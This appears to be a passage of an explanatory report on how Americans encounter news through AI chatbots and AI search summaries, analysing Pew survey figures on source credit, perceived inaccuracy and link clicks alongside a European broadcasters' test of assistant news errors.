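Pew didn't ask about a case between those two, in which a program rewrites one reporter's exclusive entirely in new words. That case may matter more to newsrooms than copying does. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI told a court in October 2026 that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats. The count comes from a defendant, and "nearly word-for-word" covers more than exact copies. But if the count is even roughly right, the public demands credit most strongly for something that seldom happens.

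Leaving out the third who were unsure on the general question would raise support for credit from 54% to 79%, which overstates how settled opinion was. If all of them had opposed credit, the result would still have been 54% to 46% in favor. Many probably had little experience to go on. In Pew Research Center's short read on the survey, Alec Tyson and Brian Kennedy report that half of adults thought they interacted with AI less often than several times a week. The unsure share was smaller in every specific case, between 19% and 25%, so at least some of the hesitation was about the abstract question rather than credit itself.

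Pew didn't specify whether "credit" meant a name, a link or a line at the end. Crediting publishers is different from getting their permission or paying them, which are the issues they are fighting over in court, so someone could want ChatGPT to name The New York Times and still think OpenAI owes it nothing. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that, as of early November 2026, the Times and other publishers suing OpenAI were waiting for a federal judge in New York to decide whether training AI on their articles is fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission.

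### One article, four judgments

Suppose an AI program writes a clear, accurate article about a city council's vote to raise bus fares. The program took the facts from a local reporter who attended the meeting, but the article doesn't name a source.

A reader might think this article is as good as what a journalist would have written. That wouldn't contradict the 41%, who were judging AI's general ability in 2024 rather than this article. A reader who counts attending the meeting as part of writing a news story might say that AI did only the easier part of the work.

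The article gives readers no inaccurate information, so it doesn't add to the problem that worries 66% of the public. Someone can be very concerned about AI's mistakes and still find no fault with the article. But readers can't tell that it is accurate just by looking at it, and it names no source they could check it against.

Then the reader finds out that AI wrote it. Pew described almost exactly this scenario in June 2025, and more than half of adults said they would feel less confident about what they had learned. The new fare is still the same, but the reader now has a different idea of who, if anyone, checked it.

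Accuracy and good writing don't excuse a failure to credit sources. If the program reused the reporter's sentences, 75% of the public would want it to name the source, and 61% would if many outlets had covered the vote. Pew has no figure for a program that reworded a story only this reporter had. Naming the reporter would resolve the objection about credit and give readers who notice the credit a way to check the facts. Pew hasn't asked whether it would also restore the confidence readers lost on learning that AI wrote the story.

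## How often Americans meet news through chatbots and AI search summaries

In August 2026, 15% of U.S. adults said they got news from AI chatbots at least sometimes, and 77% said they came across AI summaries in search results at least that often. The 77% figure covers all searches, not just searches for news.

A person who asks ChatGPT what happened in Congress has chosen to get news from AI, but someone who types the same question into Google may get an AI summary without asking for one. A visitor to a news website may also read an article that AI wrote without ever finding out.

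Surveys measure chatbot use best, because people generally know when they have used one. They are less reliable for AI search summaries, since it's easy to read a few lines at the top of a page without noticing that AI wrote them. They can't measure how often people read articles that used AI without disclosing it, because readers can't report AI use they didn't notice.

Pew does not appear to have asked how often people read AI-written news without knowing it. Respondents could report only how often they suspect it. Pew has instead used software to estimate how much AI text is online. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Samuel Bestvater, a data scientist at Pew, ran 490,000 English-language webpages, collected between 2021 and 2026, through a detection tool called Open Pangram. The tool flagged 10% of the pages collected in July 2026, and 35% of those published since ChatGPT's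 release. The 35% applies only to pages with a detectable publication date, and Pew notes that these pages are not a random subset of the web.

The tool also flagged about 1% of .com pages collected in early 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT came out. Most of those were presumably false alarms, so such errors probably account for only a small part of the 10%. The analysis doesn't show how often people read the flagged pages.

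### News from chatbots

The two August surveys, as Haner reports them, gave these answers:

| How often U.S. adults get news from AI chatbots | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Often | 2% | 3% |
| Sometimes | 7% | 12% |
| Rarely | 16% | 20% |
| Never | 75% | 65% |

The share who get news this way at least sometimes rose from 9% in 2025 to 15% in 2026. Wang and Reed give the 2026 survey's margin of error as 1.6 points, but that is for answers near 50%. The margin is about 1.1 points for 15% and about 0.9 for 9%, assuming the 2025 survey was equally precise, since it had almost the same number of respondents. The margin for the change is then about 1.5 points. The rise is at least 5 points even after allowing for rounding, so chance can't explain it.

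The growth is mostly in occasional use. The share who "often" get news from chatbots rose from 2% to 3%, and much of that increase could be due to rounding.

Pew didn't ask this question of people who don't use the internet or don't get news on digital devices, and instead counted them as "never." That is reasonable for estimating how common the habit is among all adults, but it means the 65% in the "never" group includes some people who get no news digitally.

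Chatbots are still a smaller source of news than print. In the same 2026 survey, 22% of adults got news from printed newspapers or magazines at least sometimes, and 63% got it from television, according to Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026).

The polling company Verasight found slightly more chatbot use than Pew did when it surveyed 1,690 adults in June 2026. According to its report, *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source*, about 19% got news from chatbots at least sometimes, 4% did so often and 61% never did. The 4-point gap from Pew's 15% is a little larger than chance would usually produce, but the two organizations recruit respondents differently and their questions weren't identical.

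Few Americans treat chatbots as their main source of news. In 2026, 1% of adults told Pew they preferred to get news from chatbots, compared with less than 1% a year earlier. In December 2025, Pew asked 3,560 adults where they turn first for information about breaking news. According to Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 36% named their preferred news organization, 28% search engines, 19% social media and 1% AI chatbots. Among adults under 50, only 2% chose chatbots.

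Somewhat more people used chatbots for election information. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of adults were doing so, mostly to find out about candidates or issues. Together, the answers suggest that people who get news from chatbots mostly use them alongside other sources. Someone who hears about an earthquake on the radio and asks ChatGPT about it that evening would count as a chatbot news user in the August survey but not in the breaking-news one.

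Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that 12% of adults under 50 and 6% of older adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in 2025. The age gap in using chatbots for any purpose was much larger, so many young people evidently used them for other things and got their news elsewhere.

### The errors chatbot users notice

Pew asked people who get news from chatbots, even rarely, how often they come across news there that they think is inaccurate. In 2025, about half said at least sometimes, including 16% who said often or extremely often. Another 22% said rarely or never, and 29% weren't sure. The share saying at least sometimes rose to 57% by 2026.

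The rise of about 8 points is probably a real change in the answers, since the margin of error for the comparison is roughly 4 points, allowing for the groups being smaller than the full samples. But it doesn't show that chatbots became less accurate, partly because the two groups were different. People who ever get news from chatbots made up 25% of adults in 2025 and 35% in 2026. If nobody stopped, more than a quarter of the 2026 group were newcomers, who may have used chatbots differently or been quicker to spot mistakes.

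Some arithmetic shows how much the newcomers could explain. Suppose all the 2025 users carried on and about 49% of them still reported seeing errors. To bring the whole group up to 57%, the share among newcomers would have to be

(0.57 × 35 − 0.49 × 25) / 10 = 0.77

or 77%. No age group in 2025 came close to that. The highest was adults under 30, at 59%, and the lowest was people 65 and older, at 36%. So newcomers probably don't account for the whole rise, unless many of the 2025 users also gave up and others took their place.

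Existing users may also be asking more questions, which would expose them to more errors even if the chatbots are no worse. A person who asks ten news questions a day and gets a wrong answer 2% of the time will run into an error about every five days. Someone who asks one question a month and gets a wrong answer 20% of the time will run into one about every five months, and so would report errors less often despite using a less accurate chatbot.

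Chatbot news users' answers about how often the news is wrong also depend on their ability to recognize an error, which many of them doubt. In 2025, a third found it difficult to determine what was true in the news they got from chatbots, 24% found it easy and 42% weren't sure. Younger users may report more errors because they see more of them or because they are more inclined to doubt what they read.

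### AI summaries in search results

Exposure to AI summaries rose by more points than chatbot news did, and from a much higher starting point. These are Eddy's figures:

| How often U.S. adults come across AI summaries in search results | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely often | 23% | 32% |
| Often | 22% | 27% |
| Sometimes | 20% | 18% |
| Rarely | 9% | 6% |
| Never, or don't use search engines | 13% | 8% |
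| Not sure | 13% | 9% |

The share who see summaries at least sometimes rose from 65% to 77%, far more than chance would produce in samples of this size. Eddy writes that summaries may have become more common, people may be noticing them more, or both. The fall in "not sure" answers fits the idea that people are getting better at recognizing summaries, but it could also have happened if summaries became hard to miss.

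The same difficulty affects comparisons between groups. In 2025, 62% of adults under 30 reported seeing AI summaries often or extremely often, compared with 23% of people 65 and older, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* (2025). Young adults had also heard more about AI, so they may have been more likely to recognize the summaries. The share was also higher among college graduates (57%) than among people with less education (38%).

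People can see an AI summary without reading it, but the February 2026 survey behind Gottfried's June report asked about reading directly. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* reports that 60% of adults said they ever read AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they didn't and 10% weren't sure. Among adults under 30, 72% said they read them. Because the question asked about "ever" reading summaries, these figures include people who have read only one, even if it wasn't about news.

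In 2025, Pew Research Center found that 20% of people who had seen AI search summaries considered the information extremely or very useful, 52% somewhat useful, and 28% not too useful or not at all useful. Fifty-three percent had at least some trust in the information, including 6% who had a lot, while 46% had little or none. Upper-income adults were more trusting than others. Republicans and Democrats barely differed, with 54% and 53% having at least some trust.

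These ratings, like the exposure figures, cover all kinds of information, not just news. Someone might rely on a summary for the boiling point of water but ignore one about a court ruling.

### Searching for news

In their December 2026 report, Wang and Reed found that seven in ten adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to learn more about a story or to check whether it is true. Relatively few prefer search to other news sources. Wang and Reed also examined whether people come across news in search results through website links or AI summaries, and whether they notice where the information originally came from.

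In the August 2026 survey, 70% of adults said they get news from search at least sometimes, and 77% said they see AI summaries at least sometimes. Those figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of adults must do both. These people don't necessarily see summaries when they search for news. Still, that minimum is about three times the 15% who get news from chatbots at least sometimes, so search may well be the more common way for Americans to come across AI-written accounts of the news.

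Chatbots and AI search summaries are also becoming harder to tell apart. Google is moving some searches into a conversational AI interface, a change covered in the Pew newsletter that Forman-Katz, St. Aubin and colleagues compile. A person who starts with an ordinary search and then asks follow-up questions could reasonably say they used a search engine, a chatbot or both.

### What Google users do when they see a summary

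Pew has also observed people's searches directly. In *Google users are less likely to click on links*, Chapekis and Lieb (2025) analyzed the web browsing of 900 U.S. adults during March 2025. The participants came not from the American Trends Panel but from KnowledgePanel Digital, a survey panel whose members agree to install an app that tracks their browsing. The researchers had a list of every address each person visited on a tracked device, so they could see the search terms and what the person did next.

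During the month, 58% of participants in the browsing study made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. This measures something different from the 65% who told Pew in August 2025 that they saw summaries at least sometimes. The browsing study counted anyone who made one such search in the month, whether or not they noticed the summary. Its 58% figure also excludes searches on untracked devices and other search engines.

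Users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to search pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to pages that had one.

Online publishers have blamed AI summaries for their falling traffic. The results are consistent with that complaint but don't prove it, because Google doesn't add summaries to searches at random. If summaries appear more often for simple factual questions, people might have clicked fewer links in those searches even without a summary. To measure the effect, researchers would need to show the summary to some people and hide it from others who made the same search.

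In 2024, 61% of Pew's respondents wanted AI programs to credit their sources even for information that many news organizations had reported. A link in a summary is a form of credit, but Google users hardly ever clicked one. Links may therefore satisfy readers who want to see a source named but bring publishers few visitors. Readers who don't open the source also won't find out whether the summary is accurate.

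The data included searches of every kind, and people who agree to let an app record their browsing may not be typical. But the researchers didn't have to rely on participants' memories of what they had clicked.

### How often AI assistants get the news wrong

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a test of how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries took part, including NPR. Their journalists judged more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated opinion from fact, according to ASIS International's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

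They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Journalism.co.uk's *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* says that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. These figures don't quite support the headline, because an answer can be correct and still credit the wrong source. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

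The 45% is a share of answers, so it can't be compared directly with the 57% of chatbot news users who say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. The 20% is a better starting point for a comparison. If one answer in five had a major accuracy problem, and the problems occurred at random, a person who asked five news questions would have a 67% chance of getting at least one bad answer, and a person who asked ten would have an 89% chance.

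At that rate, anyone who regularly asked chatbots about news would often see errors. Yet in 2025, 22% of chatbot news users said they rarely or never saw inaccurate news there, and 29% weren't sure. Some of them may have asked few questions, or easier ones than the journalists did. Others probably missed errors that a journalist would catch. Sourcing problems would be especially easy to miss, because spotting them usually means opening the source.

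The broadcasters have an interest in the result, because they were judging how AI companies' products handle news, including the broadcasters' own, and because the EBU and its members are pressing regulators to enforce laws on information integrity and digital services. They are also well placed to know when an assistant has misreported one of their stories. The test didn't cover the AI summaries in Google's search results, so its error rates don't apply to what most Americans see when they search.

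The EBU and BBC compared the BBC's part of the later study with an earlier BBC test, published in February 2025. The share of answers with significant issues had fallen from 51% to 37%. Around a third of answers from ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity still had significant issues, as did about half of Gemini's.

The assistants have changed a great deal since those tests, so the error rates may be out of date. Pew's figure for perceived inaccuracy rose between August 2025 and August 2026, after the BBC's measured rate had fallen. The two figures cover different periods and could both be accurate, but without a repeat of the broadcasters' test in 2026, there is no good way to tell whether chatbot users were encountering more errors or noticing a larger share of them.
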